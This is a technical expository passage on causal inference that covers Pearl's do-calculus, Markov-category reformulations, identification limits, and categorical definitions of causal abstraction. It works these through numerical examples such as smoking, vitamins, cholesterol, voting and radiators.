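In the invented data, 68% of smokers and 19% of non-smokers get cancer. Removing the box from smoking to tar leaves a "comb", a diagram with a hole in it. If every combination of values has positive probability, the joint distribution of the three observed variables determines both the box and the comb. In the box, the probability of tar is 59% for smokers and 5% for non-smokers. In the comb, the probability of cancer is 76% if we set tar to present and 23% if we set it to absent. Putting the pieces back together with smoking randomised gives a cancer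 risk of 0.59 × 0.76 + 0.41 × 0.23, or about 54%, for smokers, and 25% for non-smokers. Smoking still roughly doubles the risk, compared with a factor of three and a half in the raw data.

The general theorem covers interventions on one variable. It applies when we can separate out a piece of the diagram that contains every box the variable feeds and shares no hidden common cause with the variable's own box. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl had already published nearly the same condition in 2002 and proved it both necessary and sufficient. Jacobs and colleagues prove only sufficiency, though for slightly more general patterns of hidden variables.

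### Pearl's three rules

Pearl's do-calculus, from 1995, rewrites an expression that contains interventions until only available data remain. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, give a full statement. In each rule, someone has set the variables X, has observed W, and wants to predict Y:

- **Dropping an observation.** Observing Z as well makes no difference if X and W d-separate Z from Y after we delete all arrows into X.
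- **Exchanging action and observation.** Setting Z and observing Z give the same prediction if X and W d-separate Z from Y after we delete all arrows into X and all arrows out of Z.
- **Dropping an action.** Setting Z makes no difference if X and W d-separate Z from Y after we delete all arrows into X, and all arrows into those members of Z that are not ancestors of W in the remaining graph.

For the vitamin, start by splitting the effect according to health:

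```
 P(B | do(A))  =  Σ  P(B | do(A), U) · P(U | do(A))
               =  Σ  P(B | A, U) · P(U)
```

with both sums running over U. The exchange rule justifies replacing the first factor, since observing U blocks the path A ← U → B. Dropping an action justifies replacing the second, since taking a vitamin doesn't change what someone's health was beforehand. The result is again 0.6 for A = 1.

### The part that needs no probability

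Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Markov Categories, Causal Theories, and the Do-Calculus*, work out how much of this depends on probability. They start from the free Markov category of a causal graph, where the processes are diagrams with no numbers attached. For sets of variables u and v, the causal effect [v‖u] is the diagram obtained by using surgery to remove the boxes that produce u, leaving the wires for u as open inputs, and discarding everything outside v. In the second diagram above, removing the box marked 1 and discarding the A output gives [B‖A].

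In this category, any process connecting two variables runs from a cause to something downstream of it. No diagram leads from A back to U, so the category cannot express Bayesian inversion, or evidence in general. Fong had claimed this property for the earlier version of the category, but Yin and Zhang found that it fails there because that version lacks the normalisation rule. If x and z both cause y and we discard y, the box for y remains and still connects z to x. The more careful syntax exposed this error, which is small and easy to repair.

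Yin and Zhang's conditions use treks, which are paths without colliders. A forward trek from Z to Y follows the arrows from Z to Y. A backward trek either follows the arrows from Y to Z, or goes back from Z to a common cause and then down to Y. Only treks that meet Z and Y just at their ends count. They prove three results:

| Which treks from Z to Y pass through X | What follows |
|---|---|
| All backward treks | The effect of X on Z and Y together is the effect of X on Z, followed by the effect of X and Z on Y |
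| All forward treks | Once X is set, setting Z makes no difference to Y |
| All treks of both kinds | Once X is set, Z and Y are independent |

In the vitamin model with X empty, A ← U → B is a backward trek, so the first result doesn't apply. Its factorization does fail here, since P(A=1, B=1) is 0.39, while P(A=1) · P(B=1 | do(A=1)) is 0.30.

All three hold in both directions as statements about diagrams. A functor preserves equations between diagrams, so whatever follows from the trek conditions holds in every causal model, whether its boxes contain probabilities, possibilities or functions. But an equation can hold in a particular model even when its trek condition fails. For example, when every box is a function, a box with no inputs produces one fixed value, so U never varies and cannot confound anything. The first equation then holds despite the backward trek.

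For causal Bayesian networks in which every combination of values has positive probability, the three results become Pearl's rules with W left out. Each is weaker than Pearl's version, but Yin and Zhang show that together with ordinary probability theory they are as strong as the full calculus. The simplified exchange rule implies that setting the parents of any variable V gives V the same distribution as observing them, and likewise for all the variables not downstream of V. The rule for dropping actions implies that setting all those variables gives V the same distribution as setting only its parents. So P(V | everything not downstream) = P(V | parents), which is the local Markov property. The same argument after an intervention gives the usual formula for an interventional distribution, the product of the probabilities of each variable not intervened on given its parents. Pearl's full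 rules follow from that formula.

The vitamin model shows how W comes back. The derivation above needed P(B | do(A), U) = P(B | A, U), which the simplified rules do not state. But the simplified exchange rule gives two other equations:

```
 P(B | do(A), do(U))  =  P(B | A, U)
 P(B | do(A), do(U))  =  P(B | do(A), U)
```

Their right-hand sides must be equal. The simplified calculus therefore reaches the same conclusions without deleting arrows or checking colliders, though its derivations are sometimes longer.

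### What a complete calculus leaves to gain

Huang and Valtorta (2006) had already proved in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* that the do-calculus can derive every effect that the graph and the joint distribution of the observed variables determine. Shpitser and Pearl (2006) extended this to effects conditional on further observations in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*. For these problems, no reformulation can identify any further effects. *Causal identification with Y₀* (2025) also cites several software packages that automate identification.

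Lorenz and Tull argue that the right language is still worth having because it aids understanding, helps people who work through examples by hand, and makes the subject easier to teach. Diagrams also hold the graph and the probabilities in one object, whereas the usual formalism represents them separately. Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025), in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, add a rule for removing the normalisation steps that conditioning introduces, so that causal and counterfactual calculations can also be done by rewriting diagrams. These benefits are reasonable but limited to notation.

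A more substantial gain is that the categorical approach applies more widely, because the distinction between seeing and doing doesn't need probabilities. Suppose we know only which values are possible, and that A and B both always copy U. If we observe A = 1, then B must be 1, but if we set A = 1, B can still take any value that U can.

Cakiqi and Little (2024), in *Algorithmic syntactic causal identification*, automate identification at this level. Their algorithm works on a list of boxes with their input and output wires, and one of their examples has the same graph as the vitamin model:

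```
 before                        after setting A and discarding U

 coin :        → U, U, U       coin :        → U
 a    : U      → A, A
 b    : A, U   → B             b    : A, U   → B
```

With probabilities in the boxes, the second list gives the 0.6. With costs in place of probabilities, sums become minima and products become sums, so the cost of an outcome is the cost of its lowest-cost explanation. The algorithm translates an existing one by Thomas Richardson and colleagues, so it extends to new settings but identifies no new effects in the probabilistic case. Cakiqi and Little also read the formula for the smoking graph as a composite of functions, but passive observation of a deterministic system reveals each function at only one input, so the data would not supply what the formula needs. Outside probability, the method looks more useful for predicting interventions in a known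 model than for learning effects from data.

The completeness results also have a limit, which Kivva and colleagues found in November 2026. They consider data that come as several separate distributions, none of which covers all the variables. In their example, U is hidden:

```
 W ◀── X ◀── U ──▶ Z ──▶ T
```

The data give the joint distributions of (X,Z), (X,T) and (Z,W), and the task is to find the joint distribution of (W,T). Suppose each variable is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the correlations are c between X and Z, a between X and W, and b between Z and T. The data then determine c, cb and ca, and the answer depends on cab, which is (ca)(cb)/c. When c = 0, this formula becomes 0/0, but the answer is still determined because W and T are independent. A do-calculus derivation produces a single formula built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and Kivva and colleagues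 prove that no such formula works in every model.

For two-valued variables, treating c = 0 as a separate case would fix the problem. With more values, the general method is to solve a system of linear equations, and any solution works. No rule of the calculus corresponds to that step. Yin and Zhang's rules produce formulas of the same kind as Pearl's, so they have the same gap.

### A new result from the diagrams

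Other recent identification results have come from graph theory. *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects in MPDAGs* (2025) develops a do-calculus for graphs in which the direction of some arrows is unknown. Yin and Zhang hoped that simpler rules would make this sort of extension easier. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) adapts Richardson's graphical operations to another class of graphs.

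Barrett, Friend and Kissinger (2025) give the clearest new result from the categorical syntax in *Quantum and Classical Markovian Graphical Causal Models and Their Identification*. They wanted a theory that also covers quantum systems, which cannot be copied or passively observed, so they dropped the assumption that data come from perfect observation and asked which imperfect measurements are sufficient for identification.

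One of their measurements can serve as a bad health test in the vitamin model. It reads "low" for 80% of healthy people and 90% of the others, and it also changes their health. After a "low" reading, a person is healthy with probability 0.5, and after a "high" reading with probability 0.9. If 85% of readings are "low", half of the people must have been healthy before the test. Suppose that 50% of people take the vitamin after a "low" reading and 74% after a "high" one. Writing p and q for the probabilities that healthy and unhealthy people take it:

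```
 0.5 p + 0.5 q  =  0.50
 0.9 p + 0.1 q  =  0.74
```

The solution is p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, as in the original model. If the investigators can see A and B exactly, they can use similar equations to recover box b and therefore the effect of the vitamin.

Barrett and colleagues prove that this works whenever the possible readings are enough to distinguish all distributions and the states left after measurement are enough to distinguish all responses. They assume that there are no hidden confounders, all the mechanisms' probabilities are positive, and investigators can also leave any variable unmeasured. Essentially the same diagrammatic proof covers the quantum case, with a restricted class of processes in place of copying. So far they have proved the result for only one graph, which has three variables and the same shape as the vitamin model.

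## Two levels of causal description as a commuting square

The causal models so far took their variables as given. In practice somebody has to choose them, and a poor choice can leave an intervention without any definite effect. Medical researchers once regarded total cholesterol as an important cause of heart disease, and tested this by putting patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, trace the conflict to the choice of variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective:

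```
 detailed                               coarse

        ┌──▶ LDL ──┐
 diet ──┤          ├──▶ disease         diet ──▶ total ──▶ disease
        └──▶ HDL ──┘
```

Suppose each unit of LDL adds one percentage point to a patient's risk and each unit of HDL removes one. A diet that raises the total by five units could raise the risk by five points, lower it by five, or change it by any amount in between. The coarse model makes the same prediction for all these diets, so it must be wrong about some of them.

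### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues wanted a test for when two causal models can describe the same system. Each model comes with a list of allowed interventions. A function τ computes the high-level state from the low-level state, and a function ω matches each allowed low-level intervention with a high-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

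```
 τ applied to P_low(· | do(i))   =   P_high(· | do(ω(i)))
```

Every allowed high-level intervention must also match at least one low-level intervention, so that it can be carried out. Finally, ω must preserve order: if one intervention does everything that another does and more, the same must hold for their high-level counterparts. To see why, suppose X₂ always equals −X₁ and the high-level variable is their sum, which is then 0 when nobody intervenes. Without the order condition, ω could match "do nothing" with "set the sum to 0". The probabilities would agree, but the high-level model would describe an intervention that nobody made.

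One of their theorems covers a group of causes that affect a group of effects linearly. Replacing each group with its average gives an exact transformation if people can only set a whole group at once and every cause has the same total effect. Cholesterol fails the second condition because LDL and HDL have opposite effects.

### From exact to constructive

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) object that the definition is too permissive. Suppose the only allowed intervention in each of two models is to do nothing, and each model is certain to be in one particular state. Then a function that sends every state of one model to the actual state of the other is an exact transformation. This holds in both directions, so a model of a garden and a model of an election could be abstractions of each other. Their first remedy is to require the models to agree for every probability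 distribution over the background conditions.

That still leaves too much freedom in ω. In one of their examples, the second of two variables copies the first, while in a rival model the two are unrelated. If the only interventions allowed are setting the first variable in the copying model and setting both variables to the same value in the rival, the models always agree, even though only the copying model contains a causal link. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one if τ maps the states that the first leaves possible to exactly the states that the second leaves possible. If no high-level intervention meets this condition, the low-level intervention has no counterpart.

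They illustrate this with 99 voters and two advertisements. The high-level model replaces the voters with three groups of 33, records only the number of yes votes in each group, and replaces the overall count with the winner. Fixing every vote in the first group so that 20 are in favour corresponds to setting that group's total to 20. Making a single voter vote yes has no high-level counterpart, because it only rules out a total of 0 for that voter's group, and no high-level intervention does that.

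An abstraction is strong if every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart. It is constructive if, in addition, each high-level variable summarises its own separate group of low-level variables. The high-level model omits any low-level variables outside these groups. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful kind in practice.

They also conjecture that, apart from minor technical exceptions, every strong abstraction is constructive. John Wentworth doubts this in a forum review, *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. His first counterexample, a fluid as an abstraction of colliding particles, turned out not to satisfy the definition. His second uses scrambled variables. In a small version, two signals arrive in two slots, and a switch determines which signal goes to which slot. The high-level model tracks each signal regardless of its slot. Reading either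 signal requires knowing the switch's position, so the two high-level variables cannot depend on separate groups of low-level variables. Wentworth invited readers to find a hole in the argument, and the conjecture is still unsettled.

### The square

All these definitions compare two routes from a low-level cause to a high-level effect. One route applies the low-level kernel f and then summarises the result. The other summarises the cause first and then applies the high-level kernel g:

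```
 A  ────── f ──────▶  B
 │                    │
 s                    t
 ▼                    ▼
 A′ ────── g ──────▶  B′
```

The square commutes if t∘f = g∘s. For example, let A take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, group them as {0,1} and {2,3}, and leave B as it is:

```
 A                 0      1      2      3
 P(B=1 | A)       0.2    0.2    0.7    0.7

 A′                  {0,1}         {2,3}
 P(B=1 | A′)          0.2           0.7
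```

Both routes give 0.2 from A = 0 or 1, and 0.7 from A = 2 or 3, so the square commutes. If the low-level route instead gave 0.4 from A = 1 and still gave 0.2 from A = 0, no choice of g would make the square commute, because the high-level route has only one number for the group {0,1}.

An average would fit passively observed data. If 0 and 1 are equally common, B = 1 in 30% of the cases where A is in {0,1}. But that figure is wrong whether someone sets A to 0 or to 1. It also falls to 25% in a population where 0 is three times as common as 1. Total cholesterol has the same problem, because the effect of a given total depends on the mixture that makes it up.

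If a square does not commute, summarising the effect as well as the cause can make it commute. Suppose B has three values, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when A = 0, and 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 when A = 1. Merging the last two values of B gives probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 in both cases, so the values 0 and 1 of A can now share a group. If B has effects of its own, though, the values merged in B must also affect them in the same way, so another square must commute.

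### One square for each mechanism

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, turn this into a general definition. As before, a causal model is a functor out of a free Markov category. An abstraction then has two parts:

- A functor from high-level diagrams to low-level diagrams. It sends each high-level variable to a group of low-level variables, and each high-level box to a low-level diagram that produces one group from the groups of its parents.
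- A deterministic natural transformation, which is a family of functions that compute each high-level variable from its group, such that the square for every high-level box commutes.

The summaries have to be deterministic because models copy values. If a summary were random, two copies of the same low-level value could produce two different high-level values.

Only the squares for single boxes need checking, because every larger diagram is composed of boxes, and commuting squares placed side by side form a larger commuting square. The high-level voting model has six variables, so six squares are enough. Checking interventions directly would require going through the 64 sets of variables one could intervene on, each with many possible values. Commuting squares also stack vertically, so an abstraction of an abstraction is an abstraction of the original model.

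In an earlier categorical definition, the functor goes in the opposite direction. Otsuka and Saigo (2022), in *On the Equivalence of Causal Models*, start from a map between graphs that sends low-level variables to high-level ones and arrows to arrows. Each low-level variable then has its own map, possibly random, to a high-level variable. In their numerical example, X affects Y and Z, which both map to W. Starting from the first value of X, the route through Y, the route through Z and the high-level route all give the first value of W with probability 0.56. Although these probabilities match, the value of W computed from Y need not equal the one computed from Z.

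This limitation is serious because it affects the cholesterol example that Otsuka and Saigo use to introduce their problem. Their definition would require one map from LDL alone to the total and another from HDL alone, and neither can calculate a sum. Englberger and Dhami's functor sends "total" to the pair (LDL, HDL), so the summary can add the two. The square for heart disease then fails, as it should, because different pairs with the same sum have different effects.

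Otsuka and Saigo usefully defined abstraction without a list of allowed interventions and asked when a given model has an abstraction. For a single arrow with kernel f, an abstraction consists of summaries s and t and a stochastic matrix g such that t∘f = g∘s. They also proved that two models are fully equivalent in their sense only if one relabels the values of the other, because a stochastic matrix has a stochastic inverse only if it is a permutation matrix.

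### Which coarse graphs are possible

According to Englberger and Dhami, two operations produce every coarse graph that can be consistent with a detailed one under interventions:

- **Merge two nodes.** The new node keeps all their arrows to and from other nodes. The final graph must have no cycles.
- **Delete a node.** Its parents become parents of its child. This is allowed only if the node does not have arrows to two different nodes.

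In the garden model, we can delete the soil variable and connect the sky directly to the sprinkler using the composite kernel from the first section. Health has to stay in the vitamin model because it is a confounder, and omitting it gives the wrong effect for the vitamin.

The argument for this relies on a claim that needs a correction. Englberger and Dhami consider diagrams in which each box appears at most once, and claim that there is exactly one for each type of intervention. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, point out that this fails even for a single arrow. The garden's sky and soil have two such diagrams:

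```
 sky ───────────────────[ f ]──── soil

 sky ── discarded

          [ p ]── sky ──[ f ]──── soil
```

Only the first diagram describes the intervention, because it uses the sky that someone has set. The second discards that value and draws a new sky from p. If someone sets the sky to sunny, the soil is dry with probability 0.8 in the first diagram and 0.48 in the second.

Lorenz and Tull repair the definition by restricting it to a class of diagrams that excludes the second kind. Englberger and Dhami had claimed that their definition was equivalent to agreement under all interventions, which would make it cover every constructive abstraction. But the repaired version covers only those in which each high-level mechanism corresponds to its own piece of the low-level diagram.

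One of Lorenz and Tull's examples is a constructive abstraction that the graph rules exclude. A dial fixed at 20 degrees controls two radiators. A coarse model could omit the dial and describe two separate radiators, each at 20 degrees. Because the dial never varies, it creates no correlation, and the two models agree whichever radiator someone sets. But the graph rules forbid deleting the dial because it has arrows to both radiators. The low-level diagram copies the output of one box, while the high-level mechanisms would translate into two uses of that box. These diagrams differ in a free Markov category because they would give different results if the dial were random.

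The voting example passes the stricter test. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether most constructive abstractions of practical interest do too.

### Causal reasoning with clusters

A coarse graph can also help when nobody knows the detailed one. Suppose health in the vitamin model consists of twenty measured variables, and investigators don't know how these affect one another. They can merge all twenty into one node H and apply the do-calculus to the smaller graph. This gives the earlier formula for the vitamin's effect, with H in place of U, and the formula is correct whatever the arrows within H are. Anand and colleagues proved in 2023 that the do-calculus is valid on graphs that merge variables into clusters, even with hidden confounders. Englberger and Dhami extend the result to graphs that also delete nodes. Their proof uses Fritz and Klingler's cutting test. Each coarse box stands for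 a piece of the detailed diagram, so if cutting some wires separates the coarse diagram, cutting the corresponding wires separates the detailed one.

The converse fails because merging variables can hide an independence. Suppose one hidden factor affects both the vitamin and the first health variable, while another affects both the second health variable and the outcome. If the two health variables are otherwise unrelated, conditioning on both leaves no confounding path in the detailed graph. In the coarse graph they become a single collider, and conditioning on it opens a path. The coarse graph is safe to use, but it may miss some conclusions that the detailed graph supports.

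### Grouping by causes instead of effects

The square above groups values of a variable that have the same effects. Englberger and Dhami also reverse the vertical arrows, so that a random process fills in the low-level details from the high-level value:

```
 A′ ────── g ──────▶  B′
 │                    │
 fill in           fill in
 ▼                    ▼
 A  ────── f ──────▶  B
```

This version groups values that respond to their causes in the same way. Given the summary, the remaining details must carry no further information about the causes, so the summary is a sufficient statistic.

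They adapt the voting example to show the difference. Beckers and Halpern's groups contain voters who have the same probability of voting yes, but voters with different initial leanings can also belong together. Suppose two people vote independently. Without an advertisement they vote yes with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and with it 0.8 and 0.5. The number of yes votes then has these probabilities:

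```
                     none     one     both
 without the ad      0.4      0.5     0.1
 with the ad         0.1      0.5     0.4
```

If exactly one of them votes yes, it is the first voter with probability 0.8, with or without the advertisement. The count therefore keeps all the information in the votes about the advertisement, and the reversed square commutes.

The vote count is less useful to someone who can change votes directly. Suppose the first voter is the chair, whose vote breaks ties. With one yes vote, the high-level model predicts that the proposal passes with probability 0.8, which is right if the advertisement produced the vote. But if someone makes only the second voter vote yes, the proposal fails. Whether the count is a good abstraction depends on which interventions people care about. The two directions of the square make these alternatives explicit, whereas the 2017 and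 2019 definitions did not separate them.

### How much of this is new

The commuting condition is older than the categorical definitions. Rubenstein and colleagues had already drawn a commuting diagram and proved that exact transformations compose, and Beckers and Halpern had proved the same for a stricter notion, as Rischel and Weichwald (2021) note. Zennaro's (2022) review, *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, finds that all the proposals require abstraction to commute with intervention, at least approximately. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) uses measure theory instead of category theory, and also prevents convenient probabilities from hiding a mismatch, by requiring interventions to be consistent independently of the probabilities.

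The categorical version is more plausibly new in checking one mechanism at a time, though after the correction this method misses some constructive abstractions. Englberger and Dhami also leave open whether exact transformations fit their framework. To include them, Lorenz and Tull needed a more general definition, based on the questions people ask of a model.

The definition also applies outside probability. In Rel+, the example with 0.2 and 0.4 passes the test because B can be 0 or 1 whatever A is. The coarse model then correctly describes which outcomes are possible, even though no coarse model can give the correct probabilities.

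The commuting condition does not determine which abstraction to use. Leaving A ungrouped makes the square commute, and so does replacing both A and B with constants, which Otsuka and Saigo list as a trivial case. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that they had no criterion for choosing among exact transformations, and the categorical definition does not provide one. It can be used to rule out total cholesterol as a variable, but not to rank a useful summary above an empty one.

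## Abstraction by queries and by mechanisms

A coarse model can be right about some questions and wrong about others. Suppose every diet in a study changes LDL and leaves HDL alone. Total cholesterol then predicts each diet's effect correctly, because every extra unit is LDL. But if someone sets the total directly, an extra unit could also be HDL, and the model fails. Xia and Bareinboim note in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) that most definitions of causal abstraction are not well defined when, as here, low-level interventions with different effects correspond to the same high-level intervention.

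Lorenz and Tull include the questions in their definition of abstraction, so a coarse model can be an abstraction for one set of questions but not for a larger set. Rubenstein and colleagues had already included a list of allowed interventions in their definition, but the new one also covers questions that aren't about interventions.

### Queries

A query is a question put to a model, with specified inputs and outputs. The model's answer is a kernel from the inputs to the outputs. Here are three queries for the vitamin model:

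```
 query                                input    answer

 How likely is someone to be well?    none     P(B=1) = 0.5
 Set A and read B.                    A        P(B=1) = 0.4 if A=0, 0.6 if A=1
 Set A=1 and read B.                  none     P(B=1) = 0.6
```

The second query leaves the value of A open, and Lorenz and Tull call it an abstract do-query. Its diagram is Yin and Zhang's causal effect [B‖A], which contains only the model's own boxes. The third query is a concrete do-query, which also needs the value 1 from outside the model.

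An abstraction assigns to each high-level variable X a list π(X) of low-level variables, along with a function τ that computes X from them. Every value of X must describe at least one low-level state. The abstraction also matches each high-level query with at least one low-level query, such that this square commutes:

```
 π(X) ──── low-level answer ─────▶ π(Y)
  │                                 │
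  τ                                 τ
  ▼                                 ▼
  X  ───── high-level answer ────▶  Y
```

The square is the same as before, except that its horizontal arrows are now answers to queries instead of single mechanisms. A model's answers form a functor from the category that its queries generate, and the functions τ form a natural transformation between two such functors. In the study where diets change only LDL, the square commutes for the query "set the diet and read the risk", but not for "set the total and read the risk".

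### Two directions for matching queries

In a downward abstraction, a functor sends each high-level query to one low-level query. In the voting example, it sends the query "set the first group's total and read the winner" to "set the 33 votes in the first group and read the count".

An upward abstraction maps from the low level to the high level and usually concerns concrete values. There are 573,166,440 ways to fix the first group's 33 votes so that exactly 20 are in favour, and all correspond to setting the group's total to 20. A map from high to low would have to pick one arbitrarily, so the earlier definitions map interventions upward. The map is partial because some low-level interventions have no high-level counterpart.

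Abstract queries avoid this problem because they contain no values. If the square commutes with the inputs left open, it still commutes when we supply a particular set of votes at the low level and their total at the high level, so one equation covers all 573 million cases. A downward abstraction for abstract queries therefore yields an upward abstraction for concrete ones.

Lorenz and Tull conclude that the downward kind is more basic. Its definition is simpler, requiring only a functor and a natural transformation. They find that nearly every specific notion in the literature is essentially downward. The exceptions are exact transformations in general and abstractions that spread a high-level variable across low-level variables it shares with other high-level variables. They suspect that researchers wrote upward definitions because they were thinking of interventions with particular values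 and were unfamiliar with models that have open inputs.

They also show how to build any upward abstraction from two downward ones. They insert a third model between the low-level and high-level ones. It has the high-level variables, but it has a separate query for each low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart. This middle model is an abstraction of the low-level one, and each of its queries has the same answer as some high-level query.

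For finite models, though, both directions accept the same constructive abstractions. A constructive abstraction contains the same information in either form, and checking an equation between two kernels is the same as checking it for every input value. The downward form is shorter and makes the structure easier to see.

Lorenz and Tull also drop Rubenstein and colleagues' condition that the matching of interventions must preserve order, and suggest a stronger one. Translating a sequence of two interventions should be the same as translating each one and performing the translations in sequence, and doing nothing should translate to doing nothing. Constructive abstractions satisfy this condition automatically.

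### Earlier definitions as special cases

Different sets of queries give different notions of abstraction:

| Notion | What the queries ask | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | What the whole model does under each intervention on a chosen list | Upward |
| Constructive abstraction | What happens if someone sets any of the high-level variables, with the values left open | Downward |
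| Interchange abstraction | What happens if some variables take values that the model produces for other inputs | Downward |
| Counterfactual abstraction | What would happen in the same case under several different interventions | Downward |

The constructive case explains why Beckers and Halpern needed separate groups of low-level variables. The query that sets every high-level variable at once must map to a low-level do-query, which cannot take the same variable as an input twice. If two groups shared a variable, that variable would appear twice. An exact transformation doesn't require separate groups, because its queries treat the model's whole output as one item.

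Some queries don't involve causes. In one of Lorenz and Tull's examples, people answer two questions, A and B, in either order, and the queries are "A then B" and "B then A". Researchers have used quantum models to explain psychological effects in experiments like this. If a classical model is an abstraction of the quantum one for both queries, it predicts the same answers, so these data give no reason to prefer the quantum model. Lorenz and Tull also ask when a classical causal model explains how a quantum circuit reaches its output. Their circuits are hypothetical, and they describe this part of the work as first steps.

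### Counterfactual abstraction

A counterfactual query concerns what would have happened to the same person or system under a different intervention. Answering it requires a functional causal model, in which background variables contain all the randomness and every other variable is a function of its parents and its own background variable. We run several copies of the model with the same background values, apply a different intervention to each, and read the results together.

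Agreement about interventions doesn't guarantee agreement about counterfactuals. Suppose A records whether a patient gets a treatment, B whether the patient recovers, and U is a fair coin. Here are two possible mechanisms for B:

```
                    U = 0              U = 1
                 A=0    A=1         A=0    A=1
 B = U            0      0           1      1
 B = A xor U      0      1           1      0
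```

Under both mechanisms, half of the patients would recover if treated, and half would recover if untreated. No intervention on A or B can distinguish the two models. But in the first model the treatment makes no difference to anyone, while in the second it cures half of the patients and prevents the other half from recovering. A query for the values of B without and with the treatment, in that order, returns (0,0) or (1,1) in the first model and (0,1) or (1,0) in the second. If A and B are left unchanged, neither model is a counterfactual abstraction of the other.

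Counterfactual abstraction requires the square to commute for every query of this kind. The functions τ apply only to the ordinary variables, so the two models can have completely different background variables. Kevin Xia and Elias Bareinboim introduced counterfactual abstraction in 2024. Their version is an upward abstraction because it is a condition on counterfactuals with particular values. Lorenz and Tull derive it from a downward abstraction.

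### Matching mechanisms

Two models can give matching answers even if their parts don't correspond. A mechanism-level abstraction is a constructive abstraction that also translates each high-level mechanism into a diagram of low-level mechanisms. It must meet two conditions:

- The square for each high-level mechanism commutes.
- Translating the diagram of a high-level do-query gives the diagram of the matching low-level query.

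The second condition concerns the diagrams, regardless of which kernels are in the boxes. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* had already distinguished properties of a model's structure from properties of its distributions. This definition imposes conditions on both, and it matches the corrected version of Englberger and Dhami's definition.

The two treatment models show that even this kind of abstraction can lose information. Suppose a coarse model has no U, and B is a fair coin whatever A is. Its box for B translates into the coin followed by either of the two functions in the table. The coarse model is therefore a mechanism-level abstraction of both treatment models, although the two differ on every patient.

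Whether a constructive abstraction extends to mechanisms depends only on the two graphs and the grouping of variables. For a high-level variable X, start from its low-level group and trace the arrows backwards, stopping whenever they reach the group of one of X's parents. Let α(X) be the set of variables found in this way, including X's own group but excluding its parents' groups. These are the variables whose boxes must appear in the diagram for X's mechanism. The grouping is

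- **simple** if α(X) never contains a variable from another high-level variable's group;
- **extra-simple** if α(X) and α(Y) never overlap for different X and Y;
- **full** if, whenever Y is a parent of X and has a mechanism of its own, every variable in Y's group has a directed path to X's group.

Lorenz and Tull prove that a constructive abstraction extends to mechanisms exactly when its grouping meets the condition for the chosen kind of diagram:

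| Kind of diagram | Rules for boxes | Condition on the grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-discard | No extra rules | Extra-simple and full |
| Markov | Discarding all of a box's outputs removes the box | Extra-simple |
| Cartesian | The Markov rule, and copying a box's output equals running the box twice on copies of its input | Simple |

The theorem assumes that queries can read every high-level variable that has a mechanism, and that every low-level input has at least one possible state. When the translation of mechanisms exists, it is unique.

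The conditions get weaker down the table because each added rule makes more diagrams equal. Suppose a coarse variable "health" summarises fitness and eyesight, but only fitness affects the outcome. This grouping is extra-simple but not full. If we ask only about the outcome, the translated diagram still contains a box for eyesight, whose output is discarded. The low-level query has no such box. The Markov rule removes the eyesight box, so the two diagrams are equal as Markov diagrams but not as copy-discard diagrams.

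### A common cause that the coarse model omits

The difference between simple and extra-simple matters when the coarse model leaves out a common cause. In one of Lorenz and Tull's examples, an input determines a hidden variable, which then determines two outputs. We can get this structure by letting the hour of the day control the radiator dial from the previous section, with 20 degrees by day and 15 by night:

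```
 low-level                ┌──[ c ]── left
 hour ──[ e ]── dial ─────●
                          └──[ d ]── right

 high-level               ┌──[ a ]── left
 hour ────────────────────●
                          └──[ b ]── right
```

The high-level model omits the dial and computes each radiator's temperature directly from the hour, so a = c∘e and b = d∘e. All the boxes are functions, and the two models agree under every intervention on the radiators. This is a constructive abstraction. But translating the high-level diagram gives two copies of e:

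```
                          ┌──[ e ]──[ c ]── left
 hour ────────────────────●
                          └──[ e ]──[ d ]── right
```

The grouping is simple because the dial doesn't belong to any group, but it is not extra-simple because the dial is in both α(left) and α(right). As with the fixed dial, the translated diagram and the low-level one are different Markov diagrams. Suppose the daytime setting were 20 or 22 degrees with equal probability. The radiators would always match in the low-level diagram, but only half the time in the translated diagram, which has two copies of e. Cartesian diagrams include the rule that every box is deterministic, which makes the two diagrams equal.

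Choosing the diagrams thus means deciding what to treat as fixed. Lorenz and Tull consider Markov diagrams more natural for ordinary causal models and cartesian diagrams more natural for deterministic ones such as neural networks.

The alternative is to group the dial with the hour. Tracing back from either radiator then stops at the dial, and the grouping becomes extra-simple. But the coarse model's first variable now has to record the dial setting as well as the hour, because someone could turn the dial by hand.

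### An influence that cancels out

Some constructive abstractions don't extend to mechanisms with any of the three kinds of diagram. In Lorenz and Tull's example, a high-level mechanism has no inputs, but the low-level model can't produce the corresponding group of variables without one. A bank transfer has the same problem. Suppose two accounts contain 100 and 50 euros, and their owner transfers X euros from the first to the second:

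```
 low-level                                high-level

      ┌──▶ first account  = 100 − X       X          total = 150
 X ───┤
      └──▶ second account = 50 + X
```

The high-level model is a constructive abstraction that contains the transfer and the total, with no arrow between them. The total is 150 whatever X is, and if someone sets both balances, the total is their sum.

However, the high-level mechanism for the total takes no input, and both balances depend on X. If X is an input to the model, no low-level diagram can produce the two balances without an input, so the mechanism has no translation. If X has its own box, the translation could use that box to sample a second transfer, but then setting the first transfer wouldn't change the balances. The grouping isn't simple, because α(total) contains X, which belongs to another group.

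### Abstraction without interventions

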